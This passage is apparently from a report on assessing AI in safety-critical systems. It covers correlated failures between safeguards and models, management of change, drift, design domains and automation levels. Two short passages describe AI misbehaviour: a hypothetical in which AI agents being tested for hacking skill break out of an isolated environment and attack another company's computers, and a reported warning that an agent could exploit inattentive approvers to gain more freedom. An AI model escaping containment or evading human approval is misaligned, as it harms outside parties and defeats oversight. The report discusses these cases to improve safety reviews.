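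The emergency stop's wiring is independent of the AI, but somebody has to press the button. If that person is the remote operator, the fuel-storage rule would count the operator and the emergency stop as one layer. The button might get some separate credit if a worker is usually close enough to the vehicle to press it in time.

In the last row, the lidar system is the only safeguard left. Chambers treats its sensor as different from those of the vehicle's main AI, but the main AI already uses lidar as well as cameras. Both systems could miss a clear glass door, because it lets much of a laser beam through. Chambers does conclude from the case study that independence "cannot be assumed", since AI failures can spread from one piece of software to another.

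Engineers call the failure of several safeguards from a single cause a common-cause failure. Even a small dependence between safeguards can make a risk estimate far too low if it assumes they fail independently. In NASA's two-valve example, the 48-fold increase corresponds to a probability of only about 5 per cent that the second valve fails when the first one has.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

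In the 1970s computer scientists proposed a way to keep software working despite programming errors. Several teams would write the same program separately, and the computer would run all the versions and take a majority vote. This was supposed to work because different people would make different mistakes.

Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, and John Knight tested that idea in the 1980s. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes how 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

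Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they make is either 0 or 180 degrees. One mistake, made by more than one student, was to check for only one of these angles. In a million tests, this mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail together about once in 117 million tests. In fact, the first program failed every time the second did, so they failed together 37 times in the million tests.

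Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They warned that their result came from one application and might not extend to others. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of the voting method criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

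The obvious way to reduce shared failures is to vary the programmers' circumstances more, but Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would not help much. AI has since made larger differences easier to test. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

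Of these 48 programs, 27 never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the failures came from one error. The specification referred to the smallest circle that encloses three points, but programs from different models and in different languages calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

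### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

A safeguard may be a second model that checks the first one's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly chose the same wrong answer. In one data set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance. In another, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance.

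Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Buying a second model from another supplier therefore doesn't guarantee that the two will fail independently. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

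An analyst cannot enter these percentages directly into a LOPA sheet. The analyst needs to know how often the checker approves a wrong answer, which happens only when it gets the same question wrong in the same way as the first model. If the checker is wrong on half the questions that the first model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases, it approves 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 per cent of the errors. The analyst should then enter 0.3 for the checker, even if it rarely makes mistakes on ordinary questions.

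Adding more models may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority did not always choose that answer.

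*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 would mean that the errors rise and fall exactly together. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

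All three studies used language models, and developers train many of these on much the same text. A camera system and a lidar system receive different physical signals, so they are more likely to make different mistakes.

### Cameras and lasers

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, measured that chance. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same road scenes and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. Within 10 metres of the car, the results were:

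| | Lidar found it | Lidar missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Camera found it** | 70.9% | 10.4% | 81.3% |
| **Camera missed it** | 13.5% | 5.2% | 18.7% |
| **Total** | 84.4% | 15.6% | 100% |

The camera missed 18.7 per cent of the objects and the lidar missed 15.6 per cent. If the misses were independent, the two detectors would both have missed the same 2.9 per cent of objects (0.187 × 0.156), but they both missed 5.2 per cent. When the camera missed an object, the lidar missed it 28 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent overall. An object that is small or half hidden is probably harder for both to detect.

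The second sensor is still worth having, since it found 72 per cent of the nearby objects that the camera missed. This is much better evidence of diversity than anything in the language-model studies. But the percentages are not collision rates, because they are based on detections at single moments, and a moving car gets several chances to detect an object. They also change with the detectors used.

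Multiplying the factory lidar system's 0.01 by the same ratio of 1.8 would be a mistake, because a detector that rarely fails can get worse by a much larger factor. A detector that misses 16 per cent of objects can miss at most about six times as many when the other has failed, since it would then be missing all of them. One that misses 1 per cent could miss up to 100 times as many. If one in ten of the vehicle's navigation errors had a cause that also made the lidar system fail, the lidar system's probability of failing when navigation fails would rise from 0.01 to about 0.11.

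Different sensors can also rely on the same equipment. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that radar can keep measuring distance while the sun blinds a camera. But software faults can freeze or delay sensor data before the system combines it. Bad weather combined with a worn or misaligned sensor can also produce errors that look like ordinary clutter, so the system treats them as real.

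### Why a fence earns its credit more easily

A second row of Chambers's sheet covers a person stepping into the vehicle's path, which is also estimated to happen once in ten years. The layers are the anomaly detector (0.1), safety laser scanners that force a stop (0.01), the separate lidar system (0.01) and fencing (0.1). Multiplying these figures gives one collision in ten million years, compared with a target of one in a million years.

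The safety scanner is a conventional device with fixed rules. It can stop the vehicle when anything comes too close, whether or not it is recognisably a person. This kind of hard-wired trip is a simple runtime monitor. Because it does not depend on training data, it avoids one cause of failure that the AI layers might share, though dust in the air could still affect both the scanner and the lidar.

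A fence needs no sensor, so glare, unusual clothing and bad software updates don't affect it. It can fail if somebody leaves a gate open or a forklift knocks down a panel, but an inspector can see both problems by walking round the cell.

Even so, Chambers gives the fence a failure probability of 0.1 and the second AI system, which uses lidar, only 0.01. The lidar system may be that reliable, but the owner would find this much harder to prove than the fence's figure. As with the reactor's trip, demonstrating a failure probability of 0.01 takes about 300 trials without a failure, but here the main AI must already have gone wrong in each trial, so ordinary journeys through the factory don't count. Real navigation errors are too rare to provide that many trials, and simulated errors may not resemble real ones.

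Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at the low failure rates aviation requires. If two programs each failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. Confirming that rate would take about 30 billion hours of testing.

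The analyst may count the fence as a safeguard only if the figure of once in ten years describes how often people would enter without a fence. If the figure counts people who have already got past the fence, the fence has failed in every one of those cases. A factory also cannot fence off a vehicle completely if people have to load it.

Another remedy is to run two different programs and stop the system whenever they disagree. Knight and Leveson report that Swedish railways did this with signals, which turned red if the two programs gave different results. This method suits systems that can stop safely, and it catches any error that only one program makes, but not a mistake that both make.

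### Giving partial credit

Partly dependent layers can still be useful. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, voting reduced failures even though the programs shared mistakes. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, a group failed on an average of 131 of the million inputs, compared with 387 for a single program.

The average somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one bad program accounted for 10,469 failures, more than half of the total, and the other two members of any group could usually outvote it. Voting was much less effective against shared mistakes, and the worst groups still failed 419 times. If the programs had failed independently, the 115 expected joint failures would have been spread over 1,128 pairs, or about 0.1 per pair. A group of three contains three pairs, so it would have failed about 0.3 times in a million. That would have been a reduction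 of more than a thousandfold, but voting cut the average number of failures only to a third.

Knight and Leveson took a similar view in 1986. They thought that voting among more versions might reach the required reliability if engineers used a model that allowed for joint failures. Until there was more evidence, they advised against using voting where a failure could endanger lives.

The vehicle's owner could apply the same reasoning by estimating each layer's failure rate only from cases in which the earlier layers had failed. Suppose the owner collects 200 navigation errors from trials and simulations, and the detector misses 80 of them, a failure rate of 0.4. In drills where the detector stays silent, operators fail to react half the time. When the operators also fail, the lidar system fails 2 per cent of the time, and in half of those cases nobody reaches the emergency stop. With these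 invented figures, the vehicle would have 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0002 collisions a year.

Together, the four layers reduce the risk by a factor of 500, from one collision in ten years to one in 5,000 years. That is still 20 times the target rate. The owner could meet the target by adding a safety scanner that fails no more than 5 per cent of the time when everything else has failed.

Wen combines LOPA with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The network replaces the single probability that the operator fails with a table, which can have one entry for when the control system is working and another for when it has failed. Experts usually supply these entries, so they can be as wrong as any other judgement. Wen mentions a version that uses ranges where the data are uncertain. An owner with no data on joint failures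 can still follow the fuel-storage rule, treating the detector as part of the main AI and giving it no credit as a safeguard.

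## Assessing a system that changes or has no fixed use

Suppose the guided vehicle's owner has measured how often the anomaly detector misses the main AI's errors. If the supplier then retrains the detector, that miss rate will be for software the vehicle no longer runs. A new factory floor could make the rate just as useless, even if the software stayed the same. A risk assessment covers one design in one setting, and engineers in aviation and chemicals have long had to decide what to do when either changes.

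### Approving a design for a stated use

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, engines and propellers. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it examines software as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft, rather than certifying it separately. A program cannot hurt anybody until it is connected to something, so an assessor who knows nothing about its surroundings cannot identify its hazards.

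The functional hazard assessment rates the failure of each aircraft function on a five-step scale, from no safety effect to catastrophic. The rating determines how much evidence is required for the software behind that function. The same code might require little evidence in a cabin display and a great deal in an autopilot.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) keeps this system for AI. A manufacturer that wants to add AI to an aircraft with a standard airworthiness certificate must get the aircraft certified again. The agency wants companies to start with functions whose failure would have only minor effects, and with experimental aircraft and small drones, before moving to more critical uses.

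No regulator has a standard way to assess a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. Similarly, Khlaaf thinks it would be unproductive to insist on evaluating a general AI model for every conceivable task before assessing any particular use of it.

### Flixborough and the review of every change

Owners alter a chemical plant throughout its life, and the 1974 explosion at Flixborough showed the danger of doing so without review. On 27 March that year, staff found that the fifth in a row of six reactors had cracked and was leaking cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. They shut the plant down, removed the reactor and connected the fourth to the sixth with a bypass pipe so that production could resume.

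According to *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the staff made only limited calculations of the pipe's strength. They made none for its dog-leg shape or for the flexible bellows that joined it to the reactors, and they produced no drawing. Supports that might have prevented the failure were proposed, but The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* reports that they were not installed and that a few scaffold poles carried the pipe's weight.

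The bypass pipe held for two months. It ruptured on 1 June while the plant was starting up, probably under harsher conditions than it had faced before. The escaping vapour exploded, killing 28 workers, 18 of them in the control room. An earlier fire on a smaller pipe nearby may have caused the rupture. Even so, two months of normal running had given no evidence of how the bypass would behave during a difficult start-up.

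Chemical companies now use a procedure called management of change. In the United States, OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, requires employers that handle highly hazardous chemicals to answer five questions before they change a process:

- What is the technical basis for the change?
- How will it affect safety and health?
- Which operating procedures must change with it?
- How long will it last?
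- Who has to authorise it?

The employer must also train the affected staff before the changed part of the plant starts up. Asking how long a change will last matters because people may accept a weaker design if they think of it as temporary, as the staff at Flixborough did with the bypass.

In Britain, HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures* describes good practice as a formal review of changes to equipment, procedures, substances and people. Flixborough had undergone a change of people too, because the post of works engineer had been empty since January. According to the guidance, a change can affect parts of the plant far from where it was made, so the review has to cover the whole plant. A competent person other than the leader of the HAZOP team decides how thorough the study needs to be, based on the extent of the change and the worst accident it could cause.

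Reviews can also miss dangers. Chemicals in the cooling water probably caused the original crack in the fifth reactor, and IChemE, the professional institution for chemical engineers, questions whether a review of the cooling water would have revealed that danger.

### Retraining, drift and learning in service

OSHA's rule exempts "replacements in kind", so a technician who swaps a worn pump for an identical one needs no review. A retrained model may have the same name, inputs and outputs as the old version, but its weights are different, and there is no complete specification for showing that the two versions are equivalent. For example, retraining a pedestrian detector on night scenes also changes weights that it uses by day. A plant owner should therefore treat a retrained model as a modification, like the bypass, rather than as a replacement in kind.

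Retraining is only one way an AI system can stop matching its assessment. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing as it operates. A fixed model can also become less safe because its surroundings change, which engineers call drift.

| Change | Example | FAA's position |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The developer adds new images and issues a new version | Allowed, but each version must go through safety assurance |
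| Drift around a fixed model | The factory changes its lighting | The developer must plan for the expected range of conditions; in-service monitoring deals with departures from it |
| Learning in service | The vehicle adjusts its own weights as it drives | A research topic, which may need new regulations |

Assuring every new version takes time. If a trained trip for the reactor needs 300 trials without a failure, a supplier that retrains it every month must run 3,600 trials a year. During testing, the old version stays in service with whatever faults the new one was meant to correct. The FAA recognises that data from service can reveal a fault quickly, but that the need for assurance limits how often a developer can issue a correction. It asks for methods that are "sufficient and proportional", which leaves open how much retesting a small update needs.

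Drift is harder to notice because it can happen without anyone changing the AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that the guided vehicle's detector misses one in 1,000 workers in plain overalls but one in 50 workers in reflective jackets. If 5 per cent of workers wear the jackets, the detector misses 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00195 of all workers, or about one in 500. If a new safety rule then leads 90 per cent to wear them, the detector misses 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.0181, or about one in 55, which is about nine times the earlier rate.

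A management-of-change review could catch this, but only if the person who orders the jackets knows that clothing can affect the vehicle's detector. It would help to add a question to the review form about whether any trained component receives data about what is changing.

*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) also describes drift monitoring, a precaution that continuously checks a model's inputs and outputs for departures from the pattern established in training. Such a monitor could detect that far more people were wearing jackets.

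A monitor that checks only the input readings might not detect a change in the correct answer, which engineers call concept drift. Suppose the reactor's owner buys a more active catalyst, so that the mixture heats up faster at any given temperature. The AI adviser receives the same range of readings as before and recommends the same cooling-valve settings, which are now too low. To detect the problem, the owner would have to compare each recommendation with what the temperature did afterwards. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* finds that practical guidance on systems in operation remains vague or leaves the work to developers and operators.

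A system that keeps learning in service could in principle adapt to drift. But an assessor cannot examine every version of it, and would have to show that the learning process can never lead to unsafe behaviour. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, describes this as "likely to be infeasible in most cases" and generally assumes that training stops before a system enters service.

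European regulators are still writing their rules. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes the proposal as preparing for future requirements on AI that assists people or works in a team with them. A separate draft of EASA's technical guidance also covers reinforcement learning and more advanced automation, in which the human user may be far away or absent. A developer can train a model by trial and reward and then fix its weights, so covering reinforcement learning does not mean permitting a system to keep learning in service.

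### Stating where the assessment applies

An operational design domain defines the conditions an assessment covers. For a self-driving car, these might include the type of road, the weather and the time of day. As Khlaaf points out, evidence that a car is safe on a motorway in clear weather does not show that it is safe in a city or in snow.

The domain also limits what the assessor has to analyse. An assessor can leave out snow if the car will never drive in it, but then somebody must make sure that it never does. A condition such as "no faster than 60 miles per hour" is easy to enforce because the car measures its speed. "No unusual obstacles" would be almost useless, because the car would have to detect that an obstacle was unusual before it could stop.

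Khlaaf extends the idea to AI systems of every kind, using five categories in place of roads and weather:

- the application
- the users and other people involved
- the vector, which is the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as its training data or its screen
- protected characteristics, such as race, disability or language
- the assets at stake

One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier trained on too few images of darker skin, which makes it more likely to miss cancer in patients with darker skin. Someone reviewing only the model might see a good average score and overlook these patients.

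Khlaaf's categories are less precise than a car's domain. An assessor can use them to decide what to consider, but a category such as "manufacturing" doesn't specify when the system should switch off. For each use, the assessor still has to turn the categories into limits that a person or a device can check.

### One language model, two jobs

Adelard lists summarising plant data for operators among the possible uses of language models in the nuclear industry. Suppose the reactor's owner already uses a language model to draft letters to customers, and now wants the same model to summarise alarms in the control room. Khlaaf's categories might give these entries:

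| Category | Drafting letters | Summarising alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Office correspondence | Control of a hazardous process |
| People | A clerk who checks each draft; the customer | An operator with little time; everyone on the site |
| Vector | A false statement in the text | An alarm missing from the screen |
| Protected characteristics | Different treatment of customers with foreign names | An operator who reads the summary in a second language |
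| Assets | Customers' personal data | The vessel and the plant's records |

Suppose the model leaves out something important one time in 20 in either job. If the omission is in a letter, the clerk might notice it or the customer might call to ask about it, so the office may well accept that error rate.

The summary's effect in the control room depends on how the operator uses it. Without the summary, the operator fails to respond to the high-temperature alarm one time in ten, and once in 10,000 years the reactor overheats with its feed running. If the operator reads only the summary, never responds when it omits the alarm (a probability of 0.05), and otherwise performs as before, the chance of no response rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145. The reactor would then overheat about once in 6,900 years.

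The summary could also make the plant safer, because a long list of alarms can hide the one that matters. If an operator who sees the right alarm in a short summary fails to respond only one time in 25, the chance of no response is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.088, and the reactor overheats about once in 11,400 years. The risk can therefore go up or down with the same model and the same rate of omissions. The owner would have to test operators with realistic alarms to find out which, because good results with letters don't measure how operators respond to alarms.

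The owner could then define the control-room domain as this plant's alarms, up to the highest number per minute tested. Above that number, the software would show the plain list. The owner should also keep the model version that passed the tests and treat any supplier update as a plant modification, even if the office, which uses the model for letters, accepts the same update without review.

An operator can take a language model outside its domain by typing a new kind of question. For example, an operator who has come to trust the model's summaries might ask it whether to open a valve, a use nobody has assessed. The owner could prevent this by giving operators a screen without a text box, but that would also remove much of the model's usefulness.

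### Models with no single use

The company that developed the model may sell it to thousands of customers and know little about what most of them do with it. Bloomfield and Rushby divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps. The first five are to describe the surroundings, state what the system must do, find the hazards, set safety requirements, and check that those requirements deal with the hazards. A developer cannot easily carry out any of these steps for a general-purpose model, because each depends on the application. They conclude that the customers who build applications must do this work, and ask what general claims about a model would most help those customers. For the control room, the developer might report a measured rate of omissions in summaries of long lists and promise notice before any update.

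Koessler and Schuett looked for methods that AI developers could use to assess catastrophic risks themselves. They started from an international standard on risk assessment and added popular techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They selected ten techniques, leaving out those originally developed for hardware reliability and those meant to make people reliable at routine tasks.

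They recommend three of the ten techniques most strongly. Risk taxonomies sort possible harms into categories, so that assessors can see which ones they have neglected. The Delphi technique collects and combines forecasts from experts, who can take part anonymously. Risk matrices plot likelihood against consequence to help a company decide which risks to deal with first. A company can use all three without saying exactly what its model is for. They give STPA, which needs a diagram of who controls what, the weakest of their three grades of recommendation.

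Koessler and Schuett say that the ten techniques are "by no means sufficient" and that developers should also test models for dangerous capabilities. They cite a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, in which 98 per cent agreed that developers should assess risks before deployment and 94 per cent agreed that they should do so before training.

### Assessing abilities instead of uses

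Capability testing is now central to the leading developers' safety frameworks. A developer tests what a model can do in a dangerous field, such as breaking into computers, and adds safeguards if the model reaches a set level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two such levels, "High" and "Critical". A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too.

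Deciding whether a model has reached a level takes judgement. A model might fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the testers did not find the right way to draw it out.

There are good reasons to test a model's abilities. A developer can do so before release, when it does not yet know how customers will use the model. The tests do not depend on a list of intended uses, which criminals will ignore. And if a model cannot help anyone make a weapon, no application of it carries that danger, so one assessment covers them all. Some methods of probabilistic assessment for AI also start from what a system can do. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves call it plausible to consider the worst possibilities when the application is unknown.

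One objection to risk frameworks built around worst cases is that nobody has explained how the developers and governments behind them chose those cases. Other well-known studies of healthcare, law and education found quite different hazards. A small harm can also become intolerable when a widely used system repeats it often enough.

Capability tests also do not measure the ordinary mistakes that matter in the control room. A model that fails every test of hacking skill might still leave the high-temperature alarm out of a summary, and might write worse summaries than a model that passes them all. The tests can justify restricting a model, but a low score does not mean it is safe for a particular job. The plant owner therefore needs its own assessment as well as the developer's tests.

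Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers and governments put some representative applications through all eight steps. They also describe how nuclear engineers handle an unlimited number of possible events by choosing "design basis events", such as the largest credible tsunami, and designing the plant to withstand them. They admit it may be hard to find a set that adequately covers the uses of AI.

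### Where the system ends

More broadly, they argue that assessors draw the system's boundary too narrowly. An assessor who examines only the model leaves out the people who use it in unplanned ways and the service that delivers it. They mention the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, when a faulty update to a security product crashed computers around the world. An AI service that many companies depend on could fail in the same way, even if its model had scored well in tests.

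The tests can also fall outside the boundary. Suppose a developer tests the hacking skills of a group of AI agents in an environment meant to isolate them. The agents find a way to exchange messages, and some get out and break into another company's computers.

The isolation has then failed in two ways, since the agents can reach both one another and the outside world. An assessor who sees the evaluation only as a way to measure risk has no reason to analyse whether it creates risk. A HAZOP team could treat the test environment as a node and ask what would happen if information crossed a boundary that the designer meant to keep closed. The team might still answer badly, but every outside network would be within the scope of its study.

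The test environment also needs a new review when the model changes, even if the environment's equipment stays the same. A barrier that contained weaker models may not contain a stronger one, much as the bypass at Flixborough held until a start-up put more strain on it. A developer can apply management of change by treating each more capable model as a modification to the test environment and reviewing the barriers before that model's first run.

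## What levels of automation measure and how they change a risk rating

The risk from an AI model depends partly on its level of automation, and some standards call for more evidence at higher levels. But scales of automation measure different things, so a level means little unless the reader knows which scale it comes from.

### Four properties of one vehicle

Automation concerns who does a task, and autonomy concerns how far a machine proceeds without new instructions. Authority concerns who may overrule whom, and capability is what the machine can do. The owner of the factory's guided vehicle, for example, can change each of these separately.

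The vehicle steers and brakes by itself, so its driving is highly automated. It has little autonomy if a dispatcher has to release it for every trip, and much more if it works through a whole shift's orders on its own, even though it drives the same way in both cases. The owner sets the vehicle's authority by deciding whether a remote operator's stop command always takes effect or whether the vehicle may finish crossing an aisle first. A better detector that recognises glass doors would add capability without changing the vehicle's automation, autonomy or authority.

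Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, similarly separate a software agent's autonomy from its capability. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator may run in the background all day without supervision, while an agent with many powerful tools may stop to ask its user for feedback. They conclude that developers choose an agent's autonomy, and that it need not rise with capability.

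### What each scale measures

The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. At level 1 the human does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the action within a set time. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if its own program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human.

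The lower levels of automation measure how much choice the human has left, the middle levels measure whether the system needs the human's permission to act, and the upper levels mostly measure how much the system tells the human.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) replaced the single scale of automation with four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each function can have its own level of automation, so a system has a profile of four levels. A program that summarises the reactor's alarms is high on analysis and low on action. A motor that turns the cooling valve to whatever position the operator chooses has the opposite profile.

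The car industry uses J3016, a scale from the engineering society SAE. It divides the work of driving into steering and speed control, watching the road, and dealing with trouble when the automation can't continue:

| SAE level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
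| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, on request | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Anywhere a person could drive |

The driver's job changes most between levels 2 and 3. At level 3 the driver may stop watching the road but must still be ready to take over. The driver's job is the same at levels 4 and 5, which differ only in their operational design domain.

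European aviation regulators emphasize authority more. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning starts from the four classes of function and also includes how much authority the human keeps. It defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

| EASA level | What the AI does | Human's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full |
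| 1B | Helps the human to decide | Full |
| 2A | Decides or acts under the human's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under the human's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and the human can step in after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no human involved | Not applicable |

EASA gives examples for most of these levels. A program that suggests a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or amend is level 1B. An automatic landing that the pilot can break off is 2A, and a virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with a single human pilot is 2B. At 3A, one person might supervise a fleet of drones and end a drone's flight when an alarm sounds.

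The level definitions have changed somewhat. In the 2023 version reproduced in *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos* (Hayes and Skogstad, 2025), level 3B meant decisions that a human could not override. By 2024 it meant operation with no human user present. EASA (2026) has since described a level 0 for AI that processes information without interacting directly with a user or contributing to a decision. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of EASA's latest draft, an independent device might take over the monitoring that a human does at lower levels.

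Scales for software agents fall into at least three families. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts the scales by whether they describe how well the agent performs tasks, the agent's role, or the user's role. The same name can mean different things on different scales. On one scale of the agent's role, the "consultant" at level 2 is the AI, which a human calls on for help, but Feng and colleagues' scale describes the user's role, so its "consultant" at level 3 is the human.

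The five user roles are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator plans the work and asks the agent for help, while a collaborator shares the planning and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant gives advice and asks for changes but may be unable to take direct control. The agent contacts an approver only when it gets stuck, needs a password or needs consent for a consequential step. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

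Feng and colleagues also propose a test for assigning a level, in which an assessor first runs the agent without help, then gradually adds human involvement until the agent succeeds often enough. An agent that succeeds alone gets level 5, the highest. This seems to undo their original distinction, because the test measures how much help an agent needs, not how much its developer requires it to seek. A highly capable agent that has to ask permission for every step could get level 5 unless the assessor kept the permission requirement during the test.

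### Where a single number misleads

A single automation level can hide which function the machine performs. EASA rates AI that helps a user with information at level 1A, its lowest level for AI that deals directly with a user, and treats the user as having full authority. The control-room model that summarises alarms would also be rated 1A, but if it omits an alarm, the operator never sees that alarm and cannot overrule the omission. Parasuraman and colleagues' profile would at least show an assessor that the machine does most of the analysis. They also point out that automation changes what people do and can require new coordination from them, so taking a task away from the operator changes the rest of the job.

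Levels also change during use. A car may drive at SAE level 3 on a motorway and at level 0 ten minutes later in a town, because the SAE level depends on which feature is switched on. EASA avoids this problem by giving each AI system one fixed level, the highest it can reach, and tells applicants to choose the higher level when in doubt. This is a sensible way to decide how much evidence a manufacturer must supply, but an accident investigator can't use the fixed level to determine which mode the aircraft was in, and it doesn't describe the moments when control passes from one party to the other.

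A level may also describe what a system is intended to do. Under J3016, a prototype designed to drive without a human keeps its intended level even while a test operator sits behind the wheel. An assessor in Tempe could not have learned from the level that Uber's car relied on its operator for emergency braking.

That operator had the authority to brake at any moment, but she was looking at her phone. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) had already described a growing number of jobs in which operators had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". American law still makes the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and the final authority over its operation. Hayes and Skogstad interviewed ten experts on aviation safety and AI, and one questioned how people who do very little "for a long, long time" would know the system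 well enough to find the cause of a sudden fault. Some of the ten would hold the AI's designer responsible, while others wanted the pilot or controller to keep an active role.

Software has a similar weakness. Feng and colleagues warn that approvers may lose interest and consent to everything, and that an agent with aims contrary to its user's could exploit this to gain more freedom. An observer's off-switch is useful only if the observer notices when to press it. EASA now accepts that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

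### How a driver's control changes the rating

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic malfunctions, grades every hazardous event on severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs up to S3, for life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure runs up to E4, for situations that make up more than a tenth of a car's operating time. Controllability measures whether the driver or other people nearby can act in time to avoid the harm. At C1, at least 99 per cent of drivers could do so; at C2, at least 90 per cent could; and at C3, fewer than 90 per cent could.

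Together the three grades determine the automotive safety integrity level, from A (the least demanding) to D. QM means that ordinary quality management is enough. For the highest severity, S3, the table reads:

| Exposure | C1: simple to control | C2: normally controllable | C3: difficult or impossible to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: very rare | QM | QM | A |
| E2: under 1% of operating time | QM | A | B |
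| E3: 1% to 10% | A | B | C |
| E4: over 10% | B | C | D |

Suppose a fault in a lane-keeping system steers the car towards oncoming traffic. A head-on collision could kill, so the severity is S3, and many cars spend more than a tenth of their time on roads with oncoming traffic, so the exposure is E4. For the same fault and collision, the requirement then depends on how easily a driver can correct the error. If the system can turn the wheel only gently and the driver's hands are already on it, almost any driver can do so, and the requirement is B. If the car lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, more of them will react too late, and a controllability rating of C2 raises the requirement to C. If nobody is in the driving seat, the requirement is D.

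As a shortcut for the full table, engineers add the three grade numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. This is easier to defend than the similar mistake Wheeler found in risk priority numbers, because most steps in exposure and controllability represent roughly a factor of ten, so adding them is close to multiplying probabilities. No more than one driver in 100 fails to avoid the harm at C1, while all of them might at C3, so the two-step rise from B to D reflects up to a 100-fold increase in the share of drivers who fail.

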